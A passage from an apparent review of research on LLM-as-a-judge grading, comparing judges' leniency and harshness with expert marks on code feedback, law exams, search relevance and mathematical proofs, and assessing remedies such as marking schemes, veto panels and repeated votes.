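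Most of the judges approved more than 96% of the valid comments but typically caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. That puts H below 4% and L above 75%, about the same as Maverick's rates on QEDBench. Some models that were popular with users on Chatbot Arena were also poor at catching invalid comments.

Overall accuracy hides the problem because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. The next table applies the reported rates to 1,000 comments in that proportion, with 96% and 25% representing a typical judge.

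| Judge | Invalid comments caught (of 75) | Valid comments rejected (of 925) | Accuracy | Accuracy if half were invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 92.5% | 50.0% |
| Typical judge | 19 | 37 | 90.7% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 150 | 81.5% | 68.7% |

AICET's plain-language project page, *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, describes the typical judge as "essentially rubber-stamping everything". Approving every comment would be slightly more accurate on this set than using the typical judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro catches twice as many invalid comments as the typical judge but ranks last in accuracy. On a set with equal numbers of valid and invalid comments, the order reverses.

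The imbalance also limits how generous a judge can look. Experts found 92.8% of Qwen Coder Plus's comments valid, so a judge could overestimate that share by at most 7.2 percentage points. The largest error that any single judge made on the six expert-labeled models was an underestimate of 17.6 points, when one judge put Qwen Coder Plus at 75.2%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the main exception to the pattern, with an L of 46.5% and an H of 16.2%. Some of its apparent harshness may well come from a difference between the experts' definition of "valid" and the question the judges were given. The experts counted a comment as valid even if it only proposed a stylistic improvement or explained code that needed no explanation, and about 900 of the 5,520 valid comments were of these kinds. But the judges were asked whether each comment "accurately addresses the mistake". A judge that applied this wording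 literally, rejecting those 900 and no other valid comments, would have an H of 16.3%. This is close to Gemini's rate, though the match could be a coincidence.

All fourteen judges approved the same 26% of the invalid comments, which is the best evidence that the bias is systematic. If each judge had approved 75% of the invalid comments independently of the others, all fourteen would have approved the same comment only about 2% of the time (0.75¹⁴). Some invalid comments must therefore have features that lead every model to approve them, and adding more judges of the same kind won't expose them.

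### Outvoting the generous judges, or correcting for them

Majority voting therefore catches few invalid comments. When a comment counted as valid if at least eight of the fourteen judges approved it, the panel caught just 19.2% of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues did better with a minority veto, in which any four judges could reject a comment. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid comments, still less than a third, while approving 95.5% of the valid ones.

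Their other remedy accepts that the judges are lenient and corrects for it afterwards. If a judge approves a share A of a model's comments, solving the earlier formula for pass rates gives the share p that experts would approve:

p = (A − L) / (1 − H − L)

If the judge's L and H are known from earlier work that experts labeled, its approval rate A for a new model can be used to estimate p. But when the judge is lenient, small errors in A produce large errors in the estimate. With L at 75% and H at 4%, the denominator, 1 − L − H, is 0.21, so an error of one percentage point in A shifts p by nearly five.

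Jain and colleagues reduce this problem by using all the judges at once. Fourteen judges and fourteen sets of comments give 196 approval rates. A regression uses these rates to estimate 42 unknowns: p for each model that wrote comments, and L and H for each judge. It penalizes estimates that disagree with the expert labels, most heavily when the error is in how many invalid comments a judge catches.

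Without expert labels, the estimates of p were off by as much as 15.8 points. With labels for one model's comments, the regression matched the best voting scheme, whose largest error was 2.8 points. With labels for five models, the average error on the sixth was 1.2 points.

That was a fairly easy test, because experts put five of the six models between 92.8% and 95.4%. Guessing that each model would match the average of the other five, without using a judge, gives an average error of 2.3 points. The method also assumes that a judge's L and H are the same for every model it grades, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. And it corrects only the overall share, so it can estimate that 7% of a model's comments are wrong but can't identify which ones, and a student would still receive them.

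### Legal judgments, search results and clinical answers

The widest gap between an LLM judge and human experts comes from law. Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts, take a written exam in which they draft a judgment from a set of facts. The pass mark is 50 out of 100. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model, on this exam. The official examining committee failed all three, with scores of 37, 30 and 8. GPT-4o, given the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, scored the same answers 88, 90 and 85.

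Nearly all of the difference was in substance. For style and language, worth 10 points, the committee gave the three scripts 7, 7 and 3, while GPT-4o gave each an 8. For the use of legal provisions, worth 30, the committee gave all three 0 and GPT-4o gave all three 28. Claude's script cited articles that don't exist. Bielik's judgment was dated before the appeal it was deciding and had many other faults, but GPT-4o scored it only five points below the best script.

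Karp and colleagues report that the judgments at first looked formally correct to the committee's members too, and that the faults in the reasoning became clear only on closer reading.

A rubric and a correct analysis weren't enough to prevent extreme inflation, at least with GPT-4o, which was older than the models it was marking. Three scripts and one judge are too small a sample to show how often this happens.

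Search evaluation offers more data, but on a simpler task. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models rate how well passages answered search queries, from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). They compared these ratings with human ratings from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. Depending on the model and the year of the data, the models rated 45% to 67% of the passages higher than the humans did and only 5% to 12% lower.

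Most of these errors were mild. The judges rarely gave an irrelevant passage the top rating, but they often called it marginally or moderately relevant. If every under-rated passage lost just one grade, the published averages imply that over-rated passages gained an average of 1.2 to 1.5 grades.

Discarding the verdicts that a judge is unsure of wouldn't help much, because Yu and colleagues found that models assigned nearly as high a probability to their wrong ratings as to their right ones. The models did better when choosing between two passages of unequal relevance. They changed their choice on 24% to 45% of pairs when the passages swapped places, but on the rest they picked the more relevant passage 85% to 93% of the time. They were better at comparing passages than at rejecting bad ones, as GPT-4 was with chat answers in 2023.

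In *Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, five LLM judges and six clinicians rated answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on only four of eleven criteria. This is clear evidence that the judges and clinicians disagreed, but weaker evidence that the judges were too generous, because a judge that is too harsh would also fail to match.

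### Marks that pile up near 10

Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, tested judges on 70 research-level mathematics problems. Each problem had ten solutions: one by the mathematician who wrote the problem, and four correct and five wrong ones by models. Four open models marked every solution from 1 to 10 without a reference solution. Under the prompt's grading rules, a 10 was reserved for solutions that were complete, correct and rigorous, and high-level arguments were insufficient unless justified.

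Half of the solutions were wrong, but the two Qwen3 judges gave marks heavily concentrated near 10, especially the larger one. Given the same prompt and solutions, the two judges from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family used much more of the scale. How generously a judge marks therefore depends a good deal on its model family, so it is risky to treat all LLM judges as equally generous.

Marks near the ceiling can still indicate which solution is better. Son and colleagues marked each solution 64 times, so the averages could reveal small differences. A correct solution outscored a wrong one 69% of the time with the larger Qwen3 judge and 71% of the time with the larger GPT-OSS judge, counting a tie as half. The two judges rank solutions about equally well, but they would look very different to anyone using a pass mark of 8.

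The same experiment also suggests that judges don't easily recognize good work. The larger GPT-OSS judge scored the mathematicians' own solutions, which were often terse, above the average wrong solution on only about half of the problems. The larger Qwen3 judge did so on 67%. Son and colleagues suspect that judges give too much weight to length and conventional formatting, which would lower the scores of short correct proofs and raise those of long wrong ones.

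### Old judges and small samples

Much of this evidence concerns models that few people would now choose as judges. The three olympiad judges date from early 2025 and GPT-4o from 2024. Jain and colleagues used no models newer than spring 2025, and the search study used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. GPT-OSS, from August 2025, is the newest judge here whose marks were compared with expert verdicts in a way that shows whether they were too generous or too harsh.

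The evidence is mixed on whether newer models grade more strictly. On the olympiad solutions, o4-mini over-scored by about a third as much as o3-mini, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier. But Jain and colleagues report a strong positive bias even in the latest models they tested.

The olympiad result comes closest to having been repeated with newer models. Ospanov and colleagues also gave their judges a rubric and a reference solution, and three of the four judges compared earlier over-scored by more than a point out of 7. The solutions had planted errors but still deserved some credit, which left less room for inflation. QEDBench, whose judges include GPT-5.2 Pro, also found leniency in newer models, though at much lower rates for the best of them than Jain and colleagues found in 2025. The studies of program feedback, law and search all used models from 2025 or earlier.

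Sample sizes vary widely. The Polish study has three scripts on a single case. The 264 olympiad solutions answer only six problems, so a judge's error about one problem will recur across dozens of solutions. The 453 invalid comments in the programming study are a firmer basis for estimating a leniency rate, at least for beginners' programs.

The prompts may also have made the judges more generous. Petrov and colleagues gave their judges one marked example, a fully correct solution with full marks, so the judges had no example of a solution that earned a 1 or a 2. Jain and colleagues also gave their judges a worked example, and the one comment they print from it is valid. An example of failed work might have made either set of judges stricter. This would be easy to test on the programming data, because Jain and colleagues have released the programs, the comments and the expert labels.

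## The case that judges err in both directions

Even the most generous judges sometimes mark too low. On QEDBench, Llama 4 Maverick gave higher marks than the experts to 43% of the attempts and lower marks to 9%. For DeepSeek-V3, the shares were 34% and 20%. Gonzalez and colleagues, who report these figures, call the gap between judges and experts "bidirectional".

In its strongest form, this view is that whether an LLM judge scores too high or too low, and by how much, depends on the model, the subject and the quality of the work. LLM judges would then have no shared tendency to be generous. Measuring a judge's bias on olympiad proofs would tell a researcher little about its bias on essays, and no single correction would work for both.

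### The same judge in different subjects

Gonzalez and colleagues calculated each judge's signed bias in each of QEDBench's ten fields. The table shows the most striking results they quote, next to each judge's bias across all ten.

| Judge | Bias in all fields | Field | Bias in that field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.106 | Combinatorics | +0.36 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | +0.083 | Combinatorics | +0.30 |
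| Gemini 3.0 Pro | +0.060 | Algorithms | −0.05 |
| Grok 4 | +0.037 | Algorithms | −0.07 |
| Grok 4 | +0.037 | Complex Analysis | −0.15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.040 | Complex Analysis | −0.14 |

DeepSeek-V3's bias averages +0.04, but it reaches +0.20 in the field it grades most generously and varies by about a third of the scale across subjects.

Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kind of proof each field needs. Proofs in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, often have to construct something new, such as a one-to-one matching between two sets. The researchers think judges reward constructions that look rigorous without checking that they work. Many proofs in complex analysis (calculus with complex numbers) follow a standard recipe. Experts accept its routine steps without a derivation, while judges deduct marks when it is missing. In algorithms, the judges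 were probably penalizing correct pseudocode that departed from familiar templates.

No experiment in the paper tests this interpretation. A simple test would be to add the missing routine steps to the complex-analysis proofs. If the interpretation is right, the judges' marks should rise and the experts' should barely change.

One algorithms problem asked for a proof that a network has only one minimum spanning tree (a set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all its points) exactly when two properties hold. Half of the claim was false. One solver gave a counterexample, and DeepSeek-V3, the judge, accepted it as valid but gave the answer only 0.75, a fail, because the problem had asked for a proof. Gonzalez and colleagues present this as a judge penalizing a correct answer.

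GPT-5 Pro also noticed that the statement was false, but an expert gave its attempt just 0.25 because it went on to argue for a false claim, that the second property alone settles the matter. DeepSeek-V3 had praised the solution it was marking for establishing that same claim. If the expert is right, DeepSeek-V3 took marks off for the correct part of the solution and gave credit for a false part.

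### How much a constant judge could explain

Judges could produce this pattern while applying the same standards in every field. The formula for the pass-rate gap implies that a judge with constant error rates looks generous on weak work and harsh on strong work, and the quality of the work differed greatly between fields. Solvers had near-perfect pass rates in complex analysis, while in combinatorics the experts passed 9.1% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's attempts, 27.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 72.7% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's.

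Gonzalez and colleagues also mapped the difference in pass rates by field. They found the same pattern as in the average marks and conclude that partial credit isn't responsible for it. But a constant judge would produce the same pattern, so it can't show whether standards change between fields. The sizes of the biases are more informative.

Maverick's bias in combinatorics is larger than the share of failed proofs there would predict. Across QEDBench its bias is +0.106 per attempt, and experts failed 32.3% of attempts. If all the inflation went to failed attempts, it would average about 0.33 for each one. The three pass rates above mean that experts failed at most 78% of the combinatorics attempts, even if the other two solvers failed every problem. Inflation of 0.33 on those attempts would give a bias of at most +0.26, but the reported bias is +0.36. The difference could mean that Maverick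 is especially bad at checking combinatorics, or that the failed proofs there were worse than usual, since a proof worth 0 leaves more room for inflation than one worth 0.75.

Gonzalez and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 had a bias of −0.14 in complex analysis, which is also hard to explain if the judge is equally harsh in every field. Suppose experts passed every proof in the field. At its usual harshness rate, DeepSeek-V3 would fail 12.3% of them. It under-scored 20.1% of all QEDBench attempts, which is at most 30% of those that experts passed, so up to about 17% more might drop from 1.0 to 0.9, lowering the average by less than 0.02. The bias would reach −0.14 only if each wrongly failed proof lost nearly a full point. If those proofs got 0.5 or 0.75 instead, the bias would be between −0.05 and −0.08, about half of what was found.

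So the arithmetic predicts the direction of the bias in both fields but not all of its size. It is hard to tell whether the rest is real, because the samples look small. The combinatorics pass rates are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests 11 problems. For complex analysis, the search for published solutions gave clear results on only six problems, though the field may contain more. The quoted figures are also among the most extreme of 70 combinations of judge and field, some of which would look extreme by chance.

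Different experts marked different fields, so a judge's measured bias in a field reflects the experts' standards as well as its own. If the few people who marked complex analysis were lenient, every judge would look harsh there. Separate leniency and harshness rates for each field would help to show whether a judge behaves the same way across fields, but they wouldn't remove this problem, which would take experts who mark work in more than one field.

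### A bias of almost zero

Gonzalez and colleagues also ran their judges with a second marking scheme, which penalizes advanced theorems used without derivation. With this scheme, DeepSeek-V3 had a leniency rate of 35.1% and a harshness rate of 16.1%. In every 100 attempts, it wrongly passed 11.3 and wrongly failed 10.9, so the two kinds of mistake almost cancel out. Some of the wrong failures may simply result from the stricter scheme, because the experts had marked under the original one.

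The closest match between an LLM judge's average and an expert average comes from German law. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on 45 answers to 15 exam-style cases. People wrote 30 of the answers, half of them with AI help, and models wrote the other 15. Three reviewers marked each answer blind, out of 100, using the same rubric as the judges. An answer needs 50 to pass.

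The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, averaged 0.01 points below the reviewers on the 30 answers that people wrote, but it typically missed the reviewers' average for an answer by 10.8 points. The differences between the judge's scores and the reviewers' averages have a standard deviation of 13.4 points, so with 30 answers the true bias could be anywhere from about 5 points below the reviewers to 5 above. When Nagl and colleagues ran the same judge three more times, the bias was −0.9, −0.7 and −3.5 points.

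They then asked whether the judge could replace one of the reviewers. The test works as follows:

1. Set aside one reviewer's marks.
2. For each answer that person marked, check whether the judge or the missing reviewer came closer to the remaining reviewers.
3. Count a win for the judge if it does at least about as well overall, with an allowance of 15 percentage points in its favor and a correction for testing several reviewers.
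4. Repeat for all five reviewers. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

GPT-5.4-mini passed on the human-written answers, winning against three of the five. It won against none on the model-written answers, where its bias was only −0.47 but its typical error was 13.1 points.

The zero probably makes the judge look worse than it is. Each reviewer marked only 7 to 11 of the model-written answers. GPT-5.4-mini came closer than one reviewer on six of nine answers, but nine are too few for that to count as a win. It did clearly badly against another reviewer, coming closer on only one of 11. The pass on human-written answers is uncertain too, and Nagl and colleagues call it a promising direction rather than an established result.

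### Six judges with the same rubric

Nagl and colleagues gave the same answers and prompt to five other judges. The table shows each judge's signed bias in points out of 100.

| Judge | Answers by people | Answers by models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.01 | −0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −2.06 | +1.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.62 | +6.87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +2.11 | +5.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.82 | +18.17 |
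| Qwen3.5-397B | +8.72 | +16.67 |

These figures suggest that generosity varies by judge. Gemini and Qwen are clearly generous, while any bias in the other four is too small to establish from 30 or 15 answers. Gemini's 18 extra points are enough to turn a 32 into a pass. On a larger set of 179 model-written answers, Qwen passed 88% and Opus passed 58%.

The figures fit less well with the idea that a judge is as likely to be harsh as generous. None of the six judges is clearly harsh, and five were more generous to models than to people. Only Gemini's difference is too large to put down to chance. If someone checked Gemini on students' work and then used it to grade models, its bias would be more than twice as large as the check suggested.

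A measured bias also applies to a particular version of a judge. The provider gave no version identifiers for the model names Nagl and colleagues used, so they recorded the date of each run. If a provider changes the model behind a name, the measured bias may no longer hold, and benchmark scores can shift even when the graded answers stay the same. Having the judge periodically re-grade a fixed set of expert-graded answers would reveal such shifts.

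### Judges that mark too low

The clearest evidence of harsh judges comes from tasks other than proofs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared machine and human marks on material including essays by English learners, chatbot conversations and long answers to questions. The main runs, in September 2026, used three inexpensive LLM judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The paper also tested Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted mark and writes no explanation.

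On six of the seven sets that used graded scales, Jev and all three LLM judges gave lower marks on average than the human raters. Yu and colleagues found the reverse with search results, where small models rated far more passages too high than too low.

On learner essays from the ELLIPSE collection, Luna, DeepSeek and Jev each matched the human label only 13% to 15% of the time, and Gemini matched it 30% of the time. A human rater matched the other raters 51% of the time. The judges also agreed more with one another (average QWK 0.38) than with the labels (0.18). This could result from a shared tendency to mark in one direction or from unreliable labels.

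Rao and Callison-Burch rounded the labels in a way that makes judges look harsher on these essays than they are. They averaged the raters' marks and rounded to the nearest level, with halves going up. For 46.8% of the ELLIPSE labels, the average was exactly halfway between two levels, so rounding raised those labels by half a level. A judge that matched the unrounded averages would therefore appear to mark 0.23 of a level too low.

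Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that raters may also follow conventions that the written criteria leave out. Their judges received the criteria without examples, while the human raters had each benchmark's own instructions. A phrase such as "good control of grammar" doesn't specify how many mistakes an essay may contain, so a judge could find every mistake the raters found and still give a lower mark because it applied a stricter standard.

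One result suggests that low marking isn't inherent to machine grading. Perplexity's Decider, another decision model, gave lower marks than the raters on four of the seven sets when it chose among labels. The version that predicts a position on the scale matched 51.0% of the ELLIPSE labels, almost the same as the human figure.

The same lack of grading conventions that may make a judge too harsh on essays could also make it too generous on proofs. A judge that hasn't learned how much detail examiners expect may accept a gap for which they would deduct two points. This explanation is weaker for QEDBench, where the judges received a detailed rubric for each problem and the best of them still passed 38% of the failed proofs.

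### Pull towards the middle

A judge can also err in both directions within a single subject by marking weak work up and strong work down. One hypothetical judge, grading essays out of 100, adds 10 points to every expert mark. Another gives 30 points plus half the expert mark, which raises marks below 60 and lowers marks above 60.

| Expert's mark | Generous judge | Judge that pulls to the middle |
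|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 70 | 60 |
| 80 | 90 | 70 |

Both judges have a bias of +10 on essays that experts mark at 40 on average, so a researcher with only weak essays couldn't tell them apart. On essays averaging 80, the generous judge's bias is still +10, but the second judge's is −10. On a balanced set averaging 60, the second judge's bias is zero.

Written as a formula, a judge's typical mark is

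judge's mark = a + b × expert's mark

A purely generous judge has b = 1 and a positive a. A judge that pulls scores towards the middle has b below 1, and its line crosses the diagonal at a / (1 − b), which is 60 in the example. The die-rolling judge described earlier is the limiting case with b = 0.

The error people notice then depends on the cutoff. With a pass mark of 50, the second judge looks lenient because it passes an essay that the expert gave 40. If the same judge awards distinctions at 70, students will complain that it is harsh, because an essay needs 80 from the expert to earn one.

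When a judge can't tell how good an essay is, it can minimize its expected error by giving a mark close to the average for such essays. Avoiding zeros similarly pulls up marks at the bottom of the scale. Some QEDBench attempts contained only the problem and an error message, and the experts gave them 0. GPT-5.2 Pro gave several of them 0.25 or 0.5 while noting that they contained no proof.

### Telling it apart from generosity

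The obvious test, which groups the work by expert mark and calculates the bias in each group, can make even a perfect judge appear to mark weak work too high and strong work too low. This happens because expert marks contain errors. The work with the highest expert marks includes some that the expert over-marked, and a perfect judge will give that work a lower mark.

This effect can be large. In the German law study, the reliability of a single reviewer was 0.63, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. When one reviewer marks an answer 20 points above average, a second will put it only about 13 points above average, even though the second isn't compressing the scale. The average of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.84, so if their average puts an answer 20 points above the mean, even a perfect judge would put it only about 17 points above.

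When two experts have marked each answer, researchers can group the answers by the first expert's marks and compare the judge's marks with the second expert's. The first expert's mistakes then no longer affect the comparison, so any systematic difference that remains comes from the judge.

Nagl and colleagues report something close to this for GPT-5.4-mini, in a test of whether the judge favored answers worded like the reference solution. They measured the overlap in wording with three standard formulas. Answers with more overlap got higher marks from the reviewers, with correlations of about 0.7. But the judge's mark minus the reviewers' mark fell as overlap rose, with correlations between −0.43 and −0.54. The judge was therefore least generous towards the kind of answer that reviewers liked most, as we would expect if its marks were pulled towards the middle. Software measured the overlap,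 so random errors by the reviewers can't have produced the pattern.

This evidence is suggestive at best, because it involves only 45 answers and the judge may undervalue the reference solution's wording for some other reason. However, the judge scored AI-assisted answers 15.7 points above unaided ones across 220 solutions, while the reviewers found a gap of about 14 points in their smaller sample. If the judge strongly pulled scores closer together, it should have found a smaller gap than the reviewers did.

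The judges also differ in how widely they spread their marks. GPT-5.4-mini gave Llama 4's answers an average of 38 and Opus 4.7's 69. Qwen3.5-397B gave them 52 and 82, a similar gap but with both averages higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 38 and 83, matching GPT-5.4-mini's average for the weaker answers but exceeding it by 14 points for the stronger ones. Experts didn't mark most of these answers, so the averages can't show which spread is right.

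Subtracting a judge's average bias is a risky correction when the judge's generosity depends on the quality of the work. Gemini passed 74% of the model-written answers before any correction. After Nagl and colleagues subtracted its measured bias, its pass rate fell to 46%, the lowest of the six judges. The other five had corrected rates between 53% and 62%.

On QEDBench, all seven judges had a higher leniency rate than harshness rate, even with the stricter marking scheme. DeepSeek-V3 came nearest to balance, but it was still more than twice as likely to pass a proof that experts failed (35.1%) as to fail one that they passed (16.1%). A pull towards the middle of the scale can't explain this leniency. The pass mark is 0.9, close to the top of the scale, so a judge that pulled marks towards the middle would fail many good proofs and pass few bad ones.

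## The case that better grading procedures remove the problem

Many of the judges described so far gave each piece of work one mark in reply to one prompt. Researchers who build grading systems blame this procedure for much of the over-scoring. A human examiner trains beforehand, works from a correct solution and a marking scheme, checks one thing at a time and gets a second opinion on hard cases. These researchers argue that an LLM judge with the same support will mark about as well as an expert.

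Mahdavi and colleagues tested a judge without that support. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to go through each proof step by step, find every error and give a mark out of 7. It had no reference solution and only a general rubric, in which "minor progress" earns 2 and "one small flaw" earns 5. On solutions from MathArena, its marks differed from the human marks by 2.3 points on average. Giving every solution the average mark would have reduced that error to about 1.9. The judge's marks rose with the human ones (the correlation was 0.67), but it tended to over-score solutions worth 0 to 4 and was more accurate on those worth 5 or more.

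### What a marking scheme adds

Ma and colleagues tested how much a reference solution and a problem-specific marking scheme help judges grade proofs. Six judges marked proofs that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had written for olympiad and Putnam problems. Each judge graded with the reference solution, with the marking scheme, with both and with neither. The table gives the signed bias in points out of 7.

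| Judge | Neither | Reference only | Scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |
| Average | +1.70 | +1.31 | +0.22 | +0.71 |

The marking scheme does most of the work, probably because it tells the judge how many points each gap costs.

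Adding the reference solution to the scheme raised all six judges' scores, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. For five of them, the scheme alone also gave the smallest average error. A judge that sees the full argument may credit the solver with steps the solver left out, though these figures don't test that.

The exception was o3, which did best with both documents. With them, its marks fell within one point of the expert mark on 76.5% of proofs, up from 49.5% with neither. Ma and colleagues' experts were within one point of each other on 87.5%, so the documents closed most of the gap. When the team ran the same judge several times on each proof and combined the marks, the mean absolute error fell to 0.926, from 0.964 for the best single reading. They call the finished system ProofGrader.

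Two features of the study make these results look slightly better than they are. The experts used the same marking schemes as the judges, so a scheme that gave a step too many or too few points would skew both sets of marks in the same direction. Ma and colleagues also chose the best configuration using the same proofs they report results on, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones. Neither could plausibly explain a drop in average bias from 1.70 to 0.22.

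### When the judge can't solve the problem

A reference solution should help most when the judge can't solve the problem itself. Gonzalez and colleagues cite *No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that LLM judges fail on problems they can't solve. The early GPT-4 experiment by Zheng and colleagues fits this only partly, because GPT-4 could solve the elementary problem it misgraded.

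Ma and colleagues also report mixed results. Adding a reference solution alone helped GPT-4o, probably the weakest solver of the six judges, the most, reducing its bias by 0.73 points. DeepSeek-R1's bias started almost as high but fell by only 0.13 points.

Mahdavi and colleagues point out that solving the problem one way may not be enough for a judge to grade a partial solution that uses a different method, because measuring how much of the work is done requires seeing how that method would finish. They therefore collected many human solutions to each problem from an online forum, so that the judge could compare each attempt with the most similar solution.

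### Planted errors reverse the result

Ospanov and colleagues found that the same two documents can make judges more generous. Their benchmark, Trojan-Bench, consists of the 48 solutions to USA Mathematical Olympiad problems mentioned earlier. They took the problems, reference solutions and marking schemes from MathArena. They then picked a target mark at random, found the parts of the scheme worth the points they needed to remove, and introduced errors into the matching parts of a correct solution. Of the 71 errors they planted, 27 were logical gaps, 18 misapplied a theorem and 12 were conceptual errors such as a wrong construction. The rest were calculation errors and incomplete justifications. An error in a fundamental step could lead to deductions under several headings.

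Even with both aids, no judge reached the 0.70 threshold for QWK, let alone the experts' 0.76. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came closest, with a QWK of 0.69 using the average of 16 marks for each solution.

The next table compares judges in the "Blind" setting (no aids) and the "Full" setting (reference and scheme). The figures are averages over repeated single attempts, so they differ slightly from the earlier single-attempt results.

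| Judge | Bias, Blind | Bias, Full | QWK, Blind | QWK, Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −1.41 | −0.62 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | −0.60 | +0.96 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | +1.57 | +1.37 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.14 | +1.46 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.15 | +1.90 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | −1.00 | +1.94 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | +0.80 | +3.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

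Ospanov and colleagues ran 14 models or model versions with and without the aids. All but Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave higher marks with the aids. The aids also made GPT-5-mini, Qwen3.5-27B and Kimi-K2.5 agree less with the experts.

Differences in proof quality may explain much of why these Blind results seem to contradict those of Ma and colleagues so directly, even though both studies used GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Experts in Ma and colleagues' study gave average marks between 1.3 and 3.1, depending on the competition. The average on Trojan-Bench was about 4, since a judge that gave every proof full marks would be about 3 points too high. If so, GPT-5 without aids gave an average of about 3.4 on Trojan-Bench and between 2.3 and 4.1 on Ma and colleagues' proofs. It could have given similar marks in both studies and still seemed generous on the weaker proofs and harsh on the better ones.

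That doesn't explain why the aids push marks up on Trojan-Bench. A more likely cause is that most of each flawed solution matches the reference. A judge that compares the two will find the expected steps in the expected order and may award the points for each, even though one of them is no longer valid. Ospanov and colleagues explain the smaller judges' marking in a similar way. They think these judges treat the scheme as a list of phrases to look for and award most of the points on every line. They also found that small models often failed to follow the reference solution and invented content instead.

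Models wrote the proofs in Ma and colleagues' study without the reference, so the proofs were less likely to match it superficially. Their result is probably the better guide to grading models' own attempts. Trojan-Bench is closer to the case of a student who introduces an error while copying a published solution, or a solver that half remembers one.

### Dividing the task

Mahdavi and colleagues' system, RefGrader, replaces the single prompt with five, each with its own job:

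1. Sort the collected reference solutions into groups by similarity.
2. Find the group closest to the solution being marked.
3. Break that reference solution into its main ideas and the smaller steps under each.
4. Divide 7 points among the main ideas and write rules for partial credit.
5. Look for errors, both directly and by checking for contradictions with the reference, then match the sound and unsound parts to the rubric and give a mark.

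In the invented exercise from the start, n² is divisible by 12 and the solver must show that n is divisible by 6. The closest reference solution would show that 3 divides n, that 2 divides n, and that 6 therefore does too. The rubric might give 3 points for each of the first two facts and 1 for combining them. The solver proved that 3 divides n but wrongly claimed that 4 does. A strict judge using this rubric gives 3 points and has a specific reason to withhold the other 4.

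A lenient judge could still award the points. If 4 divides n, then so does 2, so the judge could decide that the solver reached the second fact and went beyond it. The rubric makes that decision visible, but the judge still has to make it.

Mahdavi and colleagues report that the workflow agrees with human marks substantially better than the single prompt does. They tried several ways of dividing the points, including one that gives more credit to ideas that are harder to think of and one that rewards reaching the same intermediate results as the reference. The extra prompts cost more, but the system can save and reuse most of the work.

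Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, divided the task by type of error instead. They began by rewriting proof problems so that each had an answer to check. "Prove that a + b ≥ 2√(ab)", for example, becomes "find the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) always holds". One judge checks the final answer, and four others each look for one common fault:

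- a general claim that rests on a few examples
- a logical gap
- an unjustified numerical approximation
- a mistake in calculation

A solution counts as correct only if it passes all five judges. By this standard, OpenAI's o1 solved 8% of the problems, and some models' accuracy was up to 65.5 percentage points lower than when judged on final answers alone.

Sheng and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.93 against human labels. F1 combines precision (how often the judge is right when it gives the verdict treated as positive) with recall (the share of actual positives it finds). The average includes the final-answer judge's perfect score, and the other four judges average 0.91. The calculation judge is the weakest, with an F1 of 0.80, a precision of 0.68, a recall of 0.98 and an accuracy of 71%.

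Even the F1 score of 0.80 overstates performance, because F1 does not count true negatives. The published rates imply that about 60% of the examples were positives and that the calculation judge gave the wrong verdict on roughly 70% of the negatives. A developer would want to fix that judge before relying on the panel.

Requiring five passes also means rejecting more sound solutions. If each judge wrongly rejected just 2% of them, independently of the others, the panel would reject almost 10% (1 − 0.98⁵). The minority veto that Jain and colleagues used on program feedback makes a similar trade. This is often a good trade when most of the work is bad, but it reduces wrong passes by adding wrong rejections, so grading errors remain.

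### Marking the same proof sixteen times

Repeating a judgment helps when the errors are random. If a judge's marks for the same proof vary between 2 and 5, a vote over sixteen attempts will give a steadier mark than a single attempt. But if the judge gives a flawed proof 6 every time, the vote will also be 6.

Ospanov and colleagues tested this on their four main judges, giving each the reference and scheme. They compared a single mark, the most common of 16 marks, and their own method, called MABGrader.

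| Judge | Bias: single mark | Bias: vote of 16 | Bias: MABGrader | QWK: single mark | QWK: vote of 16 | QWK: MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
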